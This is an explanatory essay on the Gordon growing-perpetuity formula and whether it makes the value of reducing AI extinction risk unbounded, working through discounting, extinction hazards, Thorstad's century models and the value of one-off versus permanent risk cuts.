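# Does the growing-perpetuity formula make the value of reducing AI catastrophe unbounded?

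## The growing-perpetuity formula and the argument from it

The Gordon formula, from finance, gives the value today of a growing perpetuity, which is a payment that arrives every year forever and grows at a steady rate. The formula divides next year's payment by the discount rate minus the payment's growth rate. The discount rate is the rate at which economists mark down future money to compare it with money today. When the two rates are close, the divisor is close to zero and the value is very large.

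Investors mostly use the formula to value company shares, whose dividends may rise for decades. A civilisation that survives also produces something of value every year, and if the yearly amount keeps growing, the human future resembles a very large growing perpetuity. An AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss caused by artificial intelligence, would end this stream of value. So the formula seems to imply that even slightly reducing the risk of such a catastrophe is worth a huge, perhaps unlimited, amount.

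Whether that is right affects how much effort should go to speculative future threats and how much to poverty, global health and climate change, as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out. Longtermists hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority today, and many of them regard AI as the leading threat to humanity's existence this century. If the value of averting an AI catastrophe had no upper bound, other causes could hardly compete.

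### Discounting and present value

Someone who puts £100 into an account that pays 5% a year will have £105 a year later, so £105 next year is worth £100 to them today. Similarly, £100 due next year is worth £100/1.05, or £95.24, today, because £95.24 would grow to £100 by then. If the £100 is due in two years, we divide by 1.05 twice and get £90.70. In general, a payment of X due in t years has a present value of X/(1 + r)^t, where r is the discount rate.

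At an annual discount rate of 5%, £100 due in fifty years is worth £8.72 today, and £100 due in a century is worth 76p.

Governments also discount, and they can set their own rate instead of using a bank's. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the guidance for British officials, sets a rate of 3.5% for the first thirty years of a project. At that rate, a £1 benefit counts for 71p if it arrives in ten years and 36p in thirty. The Treasury bases the rate on judgements about how strongly people prefer to have things sooner, how much richer they will be later (an extra pound does less for richer people), and how much to allow for catastrophe.

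### Deriving the formula

The simplest perpetuity pays the same amount each year. *Stock and Bond Valuation*, a chapter of an open finance textbook, uses a payment of $2 a year at a discount rate of 10%. Its present value is $20, because $20 in an account earning 10% would yield $2 every year forever. Adding up the present values of the payments gives the same total, with the first fifty worth $19.83 and all the rest worth 17 cents.

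Growth changes the sum in one respect. Suppose the payment next year is D and it grows at rate g, so that the year after it is D(1 + g), then D(1 + g)², and so on. With each payment discounted to today, the total is

D/(1 + r) + D(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + D(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + …

Every term equals the one before it multiplied by the same number, x = (1 + g)/(1 + r). Mathematicians call a sum of this kind a geometric series (UBC Sauder (2020) teaches the level perpetuity the same way), and there is a short trick for adding it up. Write S for the total of the first n terms. Multiplying S by x turns each term into its successor. Subtracting the result from S therefore cancels everything except the very first term and the very last:

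S − xS = D/(1 + r) × (1 − xⁿ)

Since 1 − x equals (r − g)/(1 + r), dividing both sides by 1 − x gives

S = D/(r − g) × (1 − xⁿ)

This is exact for any number of years and any two unequal rates. Now let n increase. If g is below r, then x is less than 1 and xⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total settles at

present value = D/(r − g)

which is the Gordon formula. Only the last step, dropping xⁿ, requires r to exceed g. The trouble the formula causes when growth is fast comes from taking that step when it is not allowed.

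The formula's numerator is next year's payment, not this year's. The discount rate and the growth rate must either both include inflation or both exclude it. Danielson and Heck (2014), in *The perpetual growth model and the cost of computational efficiency*, show that either choice gives the same value because inflation cancels out.

### Where it came from

John Burr Williams published the formula before Myron Gordon, in his 1938 book *The Theory of Investment Value*, which argued that a share is worth the present value of its future dividends. According to Rubinstein (2006), in *A history of the theory of investments*, Williams already noted that a share can have a finite price only if its dividends grow more slowly than the discount rate. The formula is usually named after Gordon, and textbooks still credit him with it, but Rubinstein calls the name a mistake.

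Gordon and Shapiro (1956) made the formula usable in *Capital Equipment Analysis*, which praised Williams's book as a classic but found its treatment of growth arbitrary and complicated. They wanted to know what rate of profit a company's new investments must earn to satisfy its shareholders. In their model, a company retains a fixed fraction of its income and earns a fixed return on what it retains, so its dividends grow at a rate equal to that fraction times that return. They then rearranged the formula so that the discount rate equals the dividend divided by the share price, plus the growth rate. They stated that the discount rate must exceed the growth rate, since otherwise the price would be "infinite or negative", and thought this condition easy to satisfy.

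Gordon and Shapiro started from a share price they could look up and worked out the discount rate from it. If the price is finite and the dividend is positive, the discount rate they obtain must exceed the growth rate, because the difference between the two is the dividend yield.

Gordon (1959), in *Dividends, Earnings, and Stock Prices*, added a reason to expect the discount rate to stay above the growth rate. A fast-growing company pays out most of its value in the distant future, distant payments are more uncertain, and investors discount uncertain payments more heavily. On this view, the discount rate rises with the growth rate. Later writers most often cite Gordon's 1962 book, *The Investment, Financing, and Valuation of the Corporation*, for the formula.

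### What happens as the two rates meet

With a payment of 1 next year and a discount rate of 5%, the formula gives a value of 1/0.03, or about 33, if the payment grows at 2% a year. At 4% growth the value is 100, and at 4.9% it is 1,000, so an increase of less than one percentage point in growth multiplies the value by ten.

Small revisions to the discount rate matter just as much. With growth at 4%, lowering r from 5% to 4.5% doubles the value from 100 to 200. Gordon and Shapiro noted in 1956 that when investors expect a stream to grow, changing the discount rate affects its price more than proportionally.

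If growth equals the discount rate, the formula divides by zero, but the series can still be added up year by year. Each year's growth exactly offsets the extra discounting, so every payment adds the same present value, 1/1.05 or about 0.95. The total rises in proportion to the number of years counted, so it diverges, meaning that it eventually exceeds any limit.

At 6% growth the formula gives 1/(−0.01), or −100, but a stream of ever larger positive payments cannot be worth less than nothing. *Stock and Bond Valuation* works through a similar case, a payment of $2 growing at 15% with a discount rate of 10%. The first three payments are worth $1.818, $1.901 and $1.987 today. Each payment is worth more than the one before, so the sum of infinitely many of them is infinite. In the 6% case, the exact total for n years is −100 × (1 − xⁿ). The formula drops the term xⁿ, but here x is above 1,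 so xⁿ becomes huge as n increases instead of vanishing. The −100 that remains is therefore meaningless and does not show that the stream is bad.

The table sets the formula beside the actual running totals, all for a first payment of 1 and a discount rate of 5%.

| Growth rate | Gordon formula | Total after 100 years | Total after 1,000 years | Total over all time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 33 | 31.5 | 33 | 33 |
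| 4% | 100 | 62 | 100 | 100 |
| 4.9% | 1,000 | 91 | 614 | 1,000 |
| 5% | no answer | 95 | 952 | infinite |
| 6% | −100 | 158 | 1.3 million | infinite |

After a century, the totals in the 4.9% and 5% rows are nearly the same, at 91 and 95, so no one could tell the two streams apart by observing them for a lifetime. The 4.9% total approaches 1,000 while the 5% total grows without limit, and almost all of that difference arises after the year 1,000.

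The share of a perpetuity's value that lies beyond year t is ((1 + g)/(1 + r))^t. Danielson and Heck, citing earlier work by the economist Sherrill Shaffer, report that 62% of the value comes from payments more than fifty years away when r is 4% and g is 3%. When the gap between r and g is half a percentage point, over 60% comes from beyond year 100. In the 4.9% row of the table, where the stream is worth 1,000, 95% of the value lies beyond year 50 and 39% beyond year 1,000.

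Danielson and Heck conclude that the formula is most useful for companies that hardly grow, which is when it is least needed. In his teaching slides *To Infinity and Beyond*, Damodaran warns that carelessly chosen growth rates make valuations "unbounded and useless", and he tells valuers to cap the growth rate at that of the whole economy.

Home buyers in Britain and Singapore put a price on the very distant part of a perpetuity. They can own a home outright or buy a lease of 99 years or more, and the price difference is what they pay for everything after the lease ends. Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel (2014), in *Very Long-Run Discount Rates*, compared sales of otherwise similar homes in both countries. They calculated that, under the Gordon formula with a 6.5% return on housing and rents growing at 2%, the years after the first hundred should make up about 1% of a home's value. Buyers in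 fact paid 10 to 15% less for a 100-year lease than for outright ownership. In the formula, that discount implies a gap of roughly two percentage points between the return and rent growth, which makes a perpetuity worth about fifty times its yearly payment.

The finding is less certain than it first looked. Silva and Szumilo (2026), in *Rates of discount past*, repeated the British part of the study with public records and found the same basic pattern, but it disappeared when they compared homes within the same building or accounted for the original length of the lease. The remaining evidence supports only the modest conclusion that buyers may well care about rents a century away and still pay finite prices for them.

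### The argument from the formula to AI catastrophe

Applied to the human future, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. If humanity avoids an AI catastrophe, it will go on producing value every year, and the yearly amount will grow at a constant rate.
2. The present value of everything that follows is therefore that of a growing perpetuity: next year's value divided by the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate. Call this total V, the value of the surviving future.
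3. Lowering the probability of an AI catastrophe by some amount gains, on average, that fraction of V.
4. As the growth rate nears the discount rate, V rises past every finite amount, and so does any fixed fraction of V.
5. So lowering the probability of an AI catastrophe is worth more than any finite sum.

Suppose next year's value is one year of world consumption, the discount rate is 5%, and a safety research programme lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, say from 10% to 9.9%. If value grows at 2% a year, the programme is worth about twelve days of world consumption. The same programme, with the same effect on risk, is worth five weeks at 4% growth, a full year at 4.9%, and ten years at 4.99%.

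Parts of the argument resemble work in the research literature. The *Summary* of *High Risk, Low Reward*, a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, acknowledges that the world may improve from century to century and that this raises the value of preventing extinction. It describes a race between those improvements and the mounting chance that humanity will not survive to enjoy them. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) formalizes this race. With a constant extinction risk M in each period and a population growing at rate n, humanity's expected total welfare is finite only if (1 − M)(1 + n) is less than 1. This is the same requirement as x being less than 1, with the chance of survival, 1 − M, in place of the discount factor.

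*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also finds the pattern that premise 4 predicts, at least in its direction. It models a benevolent planner who decides how much consumption to give up to remove an extinction risk from AI. The planner gives up more when AI makes the economy grow faster, because there is more to lose, and less when impatience is greater. Even with the parameter for long-run risk set as low as 0.000001, the planner gives up a substantial share of consumption. But because the sacrifice is a share of consumption, it cannot exceed 100%, however fast the economy grows.

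Gordon and Shapiro could use a share price to infer the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate, but the human future has no price. Anyone who applies the formula to it must supply both rates from theory or guesswork, and nothing in the formula prevents the two rates from being nearly equal. With a discount rate of 5%, raising the growth rate from 2% to 4.9% multiplies the answer by thirty.

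### Three things "unbounded" can mean

Premise 4 and the conclusion are different claims, though they look equivalent. People who call the value of preventing catastrophe unbounded may mean any of three things.

They may mean that it is infinite at the rates that actually hold. The bottom two rows of the table show this case. Eisdorfer and Giaccotto (2014), in *The St. Petersburg Paradox and Capital Asset Pricing*, show that the sum is infinite if g equals or exceeds r, and finite otherwise. Growth therefore has to at least match the discount rate forever. If growth exceeded the discount rate for a thousand years and then fell permanently below it, the total would be large but finite.

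Premise 4 makes a different claim, that the value has no limit as the two rates approach each other. This is true as a matter of algebra. For any sum, there is a gap between the rates small enough for V to exceed it. For V to exceed a million years' worth of consumption, for instance, the gap must be narrower than one ten-thousandth of a percentage point, and half of the resulting value would lie more than 700,000 years away. But V is still finite at every such gap, even though no ceiling holds across all of them. The world has one discount rate and one growth rate, whatever they are, and if growth is the lower of the two, V is some particular number. The step from premise 4 to the conclusion is therefore invalid as it stands. To repair it, a defender must either show that growth does match or exceed the discount rate, or settle for a weaker conclusion.

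The weaker conclusion is that the value is finite but very large. That may be enough to justify spending on AI safety, since a cut in risk worth a full year of world consumption is valuable without being infinitely so. But the exact figures, which hardly matter under the stronger claims, matter a great deal here. Anyone defending this conclusion has to estimate both rates to within a fraction of a percentage point. If the gap between them is 0.2 points instead of 0.1, the value of the programme falls by half, and if it is 3 points, the value falls from a year of consumption to twelve days.

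## Extinction risk as part of the discount rate

The 5% discount rate in the examples so far comes from finance, where it reflects what money could earn elsewhere. Welfare can't be invested to earn a return, so a discount rate for the welfare of future people needs another basis. One possible basis is pure time preference, which means caring less about welfare merely because it comes later. Another is the chance that humanity will die out before those people can live.

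### A perpetuity that may end

Let v be the value humanity produces next year, measured in welfare instead of money, and let γ be the yearly rate at which this value grows. Let ρ be the rate of pure time preference and λ the extinction hazard, the chance per year that humanity ends, given that it has survived so far. Assume all three rates are constant and nothing has value after extinction.

Humanity survives the next t years with probability (1 − λ)^t. If it does, year t has a value of v(1 + γ)^(t−1). Multiplying the two gives the expected value of that year, and dividing by (1 + ρ)^t allows for time preference. Year t therefore adds

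v(1 + γ)^(t−1) × (1 − λ)^t / (1 + ρ)^t

to the total. Each term equals the one before it multiplied by x = (1 + γ)(1 − λ)/(1 + ρ), so this is another geometric series and the derivation of the Gordon formula carries over. If x is below 1, the terms add up to

V = v(1 − λ)/(ρ + λ − γ + γλ)

When the rates are around 1% or less, γλ is tiny and 1 − λ is almost 1, which leaves

V = v/(ρ + λ − γ)

This shorter version is exact if growth, discounting and risk operate continuously and not in yearly steps.

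Next year's value v replaces next year's payment D, γ replaces the growth rate g, and ρ + λ replaces the discount rate r. A discount rate for money usually also allows for future people being richer, but ρ + λ doesn't need to, because v and γ already measure welfare. Since V is the value of the future given that the AI catastrophe does not happen, λ covers only the dangers that remain afterwards, such as pandemics, asteroids and later AI systems.

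If ρ = 1%, λ = 0.1% and value grows at 0.5% a year, the gap between ρ + λ and the growth rate is 0.6%, and V is 167 times next year's value. At 1% growth V is 1,000 times next year's value, and at 1.1% or more the sum diverges. Without the extinction hazard, V would be 200 times next year's value at 0.5% growth and infinite at 1%. A hazard of one in a thousand therefore has little effect when the gap is wide, but it can determine whether V is finite when the gap is narrow.

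ρ and λ are interchangeable in this arithmetic. A planner with a time preference of 1.1% who expects humanity to last forever gets the same V as a perfectly patient planner who faces a hazard of 1.1% a year. However, λ is a feature of the world that policy can change, whereas ρ describes the planner's attitude.

### The Stern Review's 0.1%

The best-known use of an extinction term is in the Stern Review, a 2006 study of the economics of climate change for the British government. Nicholas Stern, who led it, rejected pure time preference on ethical grounds, but still discounted future welfare by 0.1% a year because humanity might not be there to enjoy it. Tsur and Zemel (2008), in *Endogenous Discounting and Climate Policy*, note that this term represented disasters unrelated to climate policy, such as a devastating meteorite impact.

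Many philosophers share Stern's position. They see no reason why the date of a person's suffering should affect how much it matters, and pure time preference has startling consequences over long periods. At ρ = 1%, one life today outweighs about 145 equally good lives five centuries from now. Someone who discounts the welfare of people in the year 2500 only for extinction risk can still hold that those people would matter exactly as much as we do, because the extinction term reflects only the chance that they will never exist.

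Some critics of longtermism may need only the extinction term to make their case. Thorstad points out in *High risk, low reward* that a high extinction risk heavily discounts the far future, even without pure time preference. With a 20% chance of extinction every century, welfare 5,000 years away counts for about one seventy-thousandth of its full value.

Even Stern's 0.1% a year makes long-term survival very unlikely once it compounds. According to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that criticises Thorstad, it gives humanity a 90% chance of surviving a century, a 0.7% chance of surviving 5,000 years, and less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years, which is about how long farming has existed. The post describes the figure for a century as plausible and the other two as much too low.

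One possible explanation is that 0.1% is too high. The post cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks Stern exaggerated the risk at least tenfold. If value neither grows nor loses weight with time, V is v/λ, so replacing 0.1% with 0.01% raises V from 1,000 years to 10,000.

Some dangers do not recur. Nuclear war remains possible for as long as the weapons exist, so a yearly hazard describes it reasonably well. The arrival of superintelligent AI, however, may be a single transition, after which the danger largely passes if humanity survives. Including that transition in a constant λ would count it every year, forever. Applying the formula avoids this mistake if λ covers only later risks and the AI catastrophe is treated as a separate event.

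### The same calculation in centuries

Philosophers who study existential risk often measure time in centuries and leave out pure time preference. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, credits their standard model to Toby Ord, David Thorstad and Tom Adamczewski. Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, built on Ord's unpublished version. Later writers cite Sittler's manuscript under the author's other surname, Adamczewski.

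In the simplest version every century has the same value v, and humanity faces the same extinction risk q in each. A century counts only if humanity survives to the end of it, so the present one contributes v(1 − q), the next v(1 − q)², and so on. The total is

V = v(1 − q)/q

At q = 20%, the whole future is worth only four centuries like the present one. Thorstad chose 20% to represent people who are pessimistic about extinction, and their estimates are about that size. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100.

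This is close to the result of the yearly formula. A risk of 20% a century is about 0.22% a year, so v/λ is 448 years of value. The century model gives 400 because it counts no value from the century in which humanity dies out.

A lower risk makes the future longer, though perhaps not as long as people imagine when they speak of billions of years. At a risk of 1% per century, V is 99 centuries, and Sittler calculates that half of that comes from the first 69 centuries.

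So far every century has had the same value, but *High risk, low reward* also considers futures that keep improving. If the Nth century from now is N times as valuable as the present one, V at q = 20% rises from 4 centuries to 20. If it is N² times as valuable, V is 180 centuries, and with N³ it is 2,420. These totals are finite at any constant risk above zero, because the chance of surviving N centuries eventually shrinks faster than any fixed power of N grows.

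Growth by a constant percentage can keep up with the shrinking chance of survival. Suppose each century is a times as valuable as the one before, beginning with a factor of a for the first. An appendix to the same paper gives the total as

V = va(1 − q)/(1 − a(1 − q))

provided that a(1 − q) is below 1. Once a reaches 1/(1 − q), the total diverges. At q = 20%, growth of 10% a century raises V from 4 centuries to 7.3. Growth of 20% gives 24 centuries, 24% gives 124, and 25% gives an infinite total.

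Growth of 25% over a century is only about 0.22% a year. The table gives the threshold for other levels of risk, again assuming no pure time preference.

| Extinction risk per century | V without growth, in centuries | Growth per century at which V diverges | The same growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1% | 99 | 1.01% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 9 | 11.1% | 0.11% |
| 20% | 4 | 25% | 0.22% |
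| 50% | 1 | 100% | 0.70% |

Even if humanity had a 50% chance of going extinct each century, the expected total value of the future would be infinite if value grew at 0.7% a year forever. If value grew at 2% a year, extinction risk would have to exceed 86% a century to keep the expected total finite.

Population growth alone has recently exceeded all of these thresholds. World population more than tripled over the last century, as Sittler notes, whereas a doubling would offset a 50% risk. With a risk of 10%, growth of about 11% a century is enough, and after 1,500 years of it the population would be only about five times today's. Each of those fifteen centuries would have the same expected population as the first. The total becomes infinite only if the growth never stops, which both Sittler and Thorstad think implausible.

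Extinction risk alone therefore makes V finite only if the yearly hazard stays above the growth rate of value. In the earlier example, with ρ = 1% and λ = 0.1%, the sum diverged once growth reached 1.1%, and ten elevenths of that threshold came from pure time preference. With growth of 0.5% a year, V was 167 years. A philosopher who accepts the same λ and the same growth but rejects pure time preference gets an infinite total, so premise 4 of the argument is most powerful for people who think that future welfare matters as much as present welfare, as many longtermists do.

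The total can be infinite even without growth if the extinction risk keeps falling. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, points out that one such model gives finite values because it assumes the risk never drops below a certain floor. With a floor of one in 10,000 a year, humanity has a chance of about 10⁻⁴³ of surviving another million years. If the risk were instead 20% this century and halved every century after that, humanity would have about a 65% chance of never dying out. Without time preference, an endless series of equally good centuries would then have infinite expected value.

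### Does a higher extinction risk weaken the case for preventing it?

If λ belongs in the discount rate, the future counts for less in a more dangerous world. The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner conclude in *The Paradox of Doom* that people who take extinction risk seriously become more impatient, and so have less reason to invest in preventing extinction. They think this may help explain why governments spend so little on preventing catastrophes.

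Their model leaves out pure time preference, so all discounting comes from the risk of death. In each period humanity dies out with probability M, and if it survives, each individual dies with probability m. A selfish person discounts the next period by the probability of being alive then, (1 − M)(1 − m), and is indifferent between dying alone and dying with everyone else.

Someone who cares about a whole family line, or dynasty, also counts the descendants who replace the dead. If the birth rate is b, the discount factor becomes (1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b). Growiec and Prettner obtain the same long-run factor for society as a whole. When births exactly balance deaths, (1 − m)(1 + b) equals 1 and the discount factor reduces to 1 − M, because new descendants make up for individual deaths but not for the extinction of the species.

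Suppose the individual death rate m is 1.25% a year, roughly the rate for a life expectancy of 80, and the extinction risk M is 0.1% a year. A selfish person then discounts the future by about 1.35% a year, and a society with a stable population discounts it by 0.1%. If both learn that M is really 0.2%, the selfish person's rate rises only to 1.45%, while society's rate doubles. The news therefore raises the discount rate proportionally more for those who care about later generations.

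If the population grows at rate n, society's factor is (1 − M)(1 + n), which must again stay below 1 for the total to be finite. Growiec and Prettner concede that a very low M may violate this condition, but expect that other reasons for discounting would usually restore it. People who reject pure time preference may not have those other reasons. The condition also covers only population growth, so if each person's welfare grows too, M must be higher still. If only average welfare matters, population growth doesn't affect the factor, which is again 1 − M.

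So extinction risk makes people more impatient in this model, but whether it also weakens the motive to prevent extinction depends on what an investment does. Some investments merely pay off later, such as a sea wall that will provide a fixed benefit in fifty years. With ρ = 1%, that benefit counts for 58% of its full value if λ is 0.1%, and for 37% if λ is 1%. Growiec and Prettner are right about investments like this, because the more likely humanity is to die out first, the less reason there is to build the wall.

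An investment that removes the hazard itself is different. It raises the value of the future from v/(ρ + λ − γ) to v/(ρ − γ), and the gain is the difference between them:

gain = vλ/((ρ − γ)(ρ + λ − γ))

This holds if ρ exceeds γ, since otherwise the future without the hazard has infinite value. The gain from removing the hazard rises with λ, because a greater hazard lowers the value of the future as it stands. With ρ = 1% and γ = 0.5%, a safe future is worth 200 years of present value. Removing a hazard of 0.1% gains 33 of those years, removing 0.5% gains 100, and removing 1% gains 133.

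Weaker forms of the paradox remain. Permanently lowering the hazard by 0.01 percentage points adds 2.8 years of present value if λ starts at 0.1%, but only about five months if it starts at 1%, because the remaining danger is much greater. Delay can have a similar effect. A remedy that takes fifty years to work and then removes the hazard entirely is worth 25 years of present value at λ = 0.1% and 63 years at 1%. At 5% a year it is worth only 12 years, because humanity would probably be extinct before the remedy was ready.

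Growiec and Prettner allow one exception to their conclusion. If people believe that a particular measure will lower extinction risk, they can approve it and revise their estimate of the risk downwards at the same time. Their examples include certain kinds of safety research and pausing the development of dangerous AI capabilities. But this exception covers almost every investment in preventing extinction, since there is little reason to adopt a measure that nobody expects to lower the risk. The paradox is then only a warning that alarm without a credible remedy may make people live for the present.

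Acknowledging the risk also seems no worse than ignoring it. *The Paradox of Doom* describes governments as behaving as if M were about zero. Someone who believed M was about zero would see nothing to gain from prevention, and the gain formula does give zero at λ = 0. Learning that the hazard is real would give them a reason to reduce it.

Tsur and Zemel reached a similar answer in 2008, in a model of abrupt climate change. Their catastrophe cuts consumption to a fixed level, from which growth resumes, rather than causing extinction. They add its hazard to the discount rate. Climate policy partly determines this rate, because the hazard depends on how much greenhouse gas has accumulated. Adding the hazard therefore need not weaken the case for acting early, although they remark that it seems to at first glance. In a growing economy, the best policy in their model ends emissions within a finite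 time, and the hazard then gradually disappears.

In the unregulated market of the same model, emissions instead rise to the highest profitable level and stay there. Households and firms know about the danger and discount the future because of it, but each takes the hazard as given because the effect of its own emissions is spread over everyone. As in the situation Growiec and Prettner describe, the risk makes them impatient and they have no motive to reduce it. Tsur and Zemel propose an emissions tax that charges each polluter for the increase in the hazard.

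## Why a cut in risk is not a growing cash flow

A research programme can raise the probability that humanity survives, but a probability does not compound like a growing cash flow. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, no programme can ever reduce it by more than ten percentage points. However, V, the value of the future that survival makes possible, can grow without limit.

The value of a cut in risk is therefore the change in the chance of survival multiplied by V. That change is at most the risk that existed beforehand. V equals v/s, where s = ρ + λ − γ is the gap between discounting and growth. With ρ = 1%, λ = 0.1% and γ = 0.5%, as before, s is 0.6% and V is 167 times next year's value, or 167 years for short.

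### A cut made once

Suppose the AI catastrophe has probability p and happens either soon or never. The expected value of the future is then (1 − p)V. A programme that lowers p by Δp raises this to (1 − p + Δp)V, so

value of a one-off cut = Δp × V

At these rates one percentage point is worth 1.7 years of value, and removing a 10% risk altogether is worth 17 years.

Any change in humanity's chance of survival is multiplied by V, whatever causes it. An asteroid survey that raises that chance by one percentage point adds as much value as AI safety work that does the same, and a reckless experiment that lowers it by a point loses that amount. So if the formula made the value of AI safety unbounded, it would do the same for everything else that affects whether humanity survives.

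Postponing a danger is worth much less than preventing it. Suppose a pause delays a 10% risk of catastrophe by ten years but leaves it at 10%. Humanity gains ten years in the one case in ten where the catastrophe happens, so the pause is worth about one year of value, however large V is. This ignores any benefits AI would have brought in the meantime. If researchers use the pause to cut the risk to 9%, they add about another 1.6 years of value, and only this addition grows with V.

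### Cuts that last

Other measures lower the yearly hazard λ by δ for T years, after which it returns to its old level. Each year of the cut adds about δ to the chance of survival, so over a fairly short period the cut is worth about δT × V. Lowering the yearly hazard by 0.05 percentage points for twenty years reduces the total risk by about one percentage point and is worth 1.6 years. This is slightly less than the one-off cut is worth, because part of the future's present value has passed before the later years of protection begin.

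A permanent cut changes the gap itself, from s to s − δ. It raises V from v/s to v/(s − δ), and the difference is

value of a permanent cut = vδ/(s(s − δ))

At s = 0.6%, permanently lowering the annual hazard by δ = 0.05 percentage points is worth 15 years. The same cut lasting only T years is worth 1 − e^(−(s − δ)T) times as much. Half of the 15 years comes from the first 126 years of the cut, and 94% from the first 500.

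When δ is small compared with s, the permanent cut is worth roughly vδ/s², so its value is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. The gap is squared because a narrower gap makes survival more valuable and also makes protection in the distant future matter more. The table gives the value, in years, of each kind of cut.

| Gap s | V | One point, once | 0.05 points a year for 20 years | 0.05 points a year forever |
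|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 167 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 15 |
| 0.3% | 333 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 67 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.06% | 1,667 | 17 | 17 | 8,333 |
| 0.05% | 2,000 | 20 | 20 | infinite |

The bottom row is the only case in which the cut itself makes the sum diverge. V is finite until the permanent cut closes the gap. A temporary cut can't make the sum diverge, because the total is then a finite number of protected years followed by a future of finite value.

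Even a permanent cut can make the sum diverge only if pure time preference, ρ, does not exceed the growth of value, γ. A cut cannot remove more hazard than there is, so δ is at most λ and the gap is at least ρ − γ. In the earlier example ρ exceeds γ, so removing the whole hazard forever raises V only from 167 years to 200. For someone with no pure time preference who expects value to grow by 0.05% a year against a hazard of 0.1%, halving the hazard forever has infinite value (bottom row of the table).

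### When the danger returns

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad uses the century model, with constant value v and constant risk q, to calculate the value of making the present century safer. An action that reduces this century's risk by a fraction f, from q to (1 − f)q, and leaves later risks unchanged is worth fv. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half the value of a century, and eliminating it is worth the value of one century.

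The original level of risk does not affect the value of the action, because a higher risk leaves more to remove this century but also threatens every later century. The action adds fq to the chance of surviving this century. If humanity survives, it gets v from this century and v(1 − q)/q from later ones, for a total of v/q. Multiplying fq by v/q gives fv. If q is 20%, halving this century's risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of reaching a future worth five centuries. If q is 2%, halving it adds one point to the chance of reaching a future worth fifty. The gain in both cases is worth half a century.

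The yearly formula gives the same result. If yearly value stays constant and is not discounted, removing a fraction f of the hazard for T years gains fλT × v/λ = fTv, the value of fT years. Thorstad also notes that removing all extinction risk for the next N centuries gains the value of N centuries.

Cutting risk by a fixed number of percentage points is worth less in a more dangerous world. Cutting this century's risk by 0.1 points gains half a century if the risk is 0.2%, but only half a year if it is 20%. Thorstad concludes that people who think extinction is more likely have less reason to consider preventing it astronomically valuable, unless they expect the danger to pass.

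Making every century safer helps more, though perhaps less than one would expect. Thorstad values permanently cutting the risk by a fraction f at fv/((1 − f)q), which is the permanent-cut formula with s = q and δ = fq. If the risk is 20% per century, reducing it in all future centuries by a tenth is worth five-ninths of a century, and reducing it by nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries. Only complete and permanent safety has infinite value in this model, and Thorstad knows of no proposed measure that could provide it.

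### How growth changes the result

If later centuries are better than this one, surviving to reach them is worth more. At q = 20%, a 10% relative cut in risk raises the chance of surviving this century from 80% to 82%. That makes every century from now on one fortieth more likely, so the cut is worth one fortieth of V. This is 0.1 centuries if value stays constant (V = 4), 0.5 if it grows linearly (V = 20), 4.5 if quadratically (V = 180) and 60.5 if cubically (V = 2,420).

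*High risk, low reward* gives the general formulas fv/q for linear growth, fv(2 − q)/q² for quadratic growth and fv(q² − 6q + 6)/q³ for cubic growth. The table gives the value, in present centuries, of a 10% relative cut in this century's risk.

| Growth of value | q = 20% | q = 2% | q = 0.2% | q = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 | 5 million |
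| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million | 75 billion |

The faster value grows, the more a low risk matters, because most of the value then lies in centuries that only a fairly safe civilisation is likely to reach. Under quadratic growth, someone who puts the risk at 0.2% should value the cut about 11,000 times as highly as someone who puts it at 20%. All the entries are still finite, and some of the largest come from removing very little risk. At q = 0.02%, a 10% cut removes 0.002 percentage points.

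Exponential growth can make the value infinite. If each century is a times as valuable as the one before, an appendix to the paper gives the value of the cut in two terms, which simplify to

fqav/(1 − a(1 − q))

With 20% growth per century and a 20% risk, a is 1.2 and a 10% cut in risk gains 0.024/0.04 = 0.6 centuries. The formula reproduces every finite entry in Thorstad's table, and the next table is based on that one. The growth rates are per century, although they are labelled annual in one sentence of the appendix.

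| Growth per century | q = 0.1% | q = 1% | q = 10% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1% | diverges | 10.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10% | diverges | diverges | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 20% | diverges | diverges | diverges | 0.6 |

At a risk of 1% per century, the cut adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of survival in every row. It is worth about a tenth of a century when growth is 0.1%, ten centuries when growth is 1%, and an infinite amount when growth is 10%. The whole difference must therefore come from V.

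In the entries that diverge, the future is infinitely valuable both with and without the cut, so subtracting one value from the other gives no definite answer. But we can compare the two futures century by century. The cut makes each century slightly more likely to happen, and the sum of these differences grows without limit.

### Matching the probability to the future

Many calculations of the value of survival are wrong because they combine a cut in one kind of risk with a V that ignores the other kinds. Thorstad (2023) examines a well-known estimate in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. The estimate is by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who supposes that the Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives over the next billion years. Lowering the probability of catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average.

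The multiplication is correct if the probability is that of surviving the whole billion years. But to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, humanity must keep the risk below about two in a million per century. Averting a single danger this century does much less, because it only makes humanity more likely to survive to face the later dangers. A V that includes λ already accounts for those.

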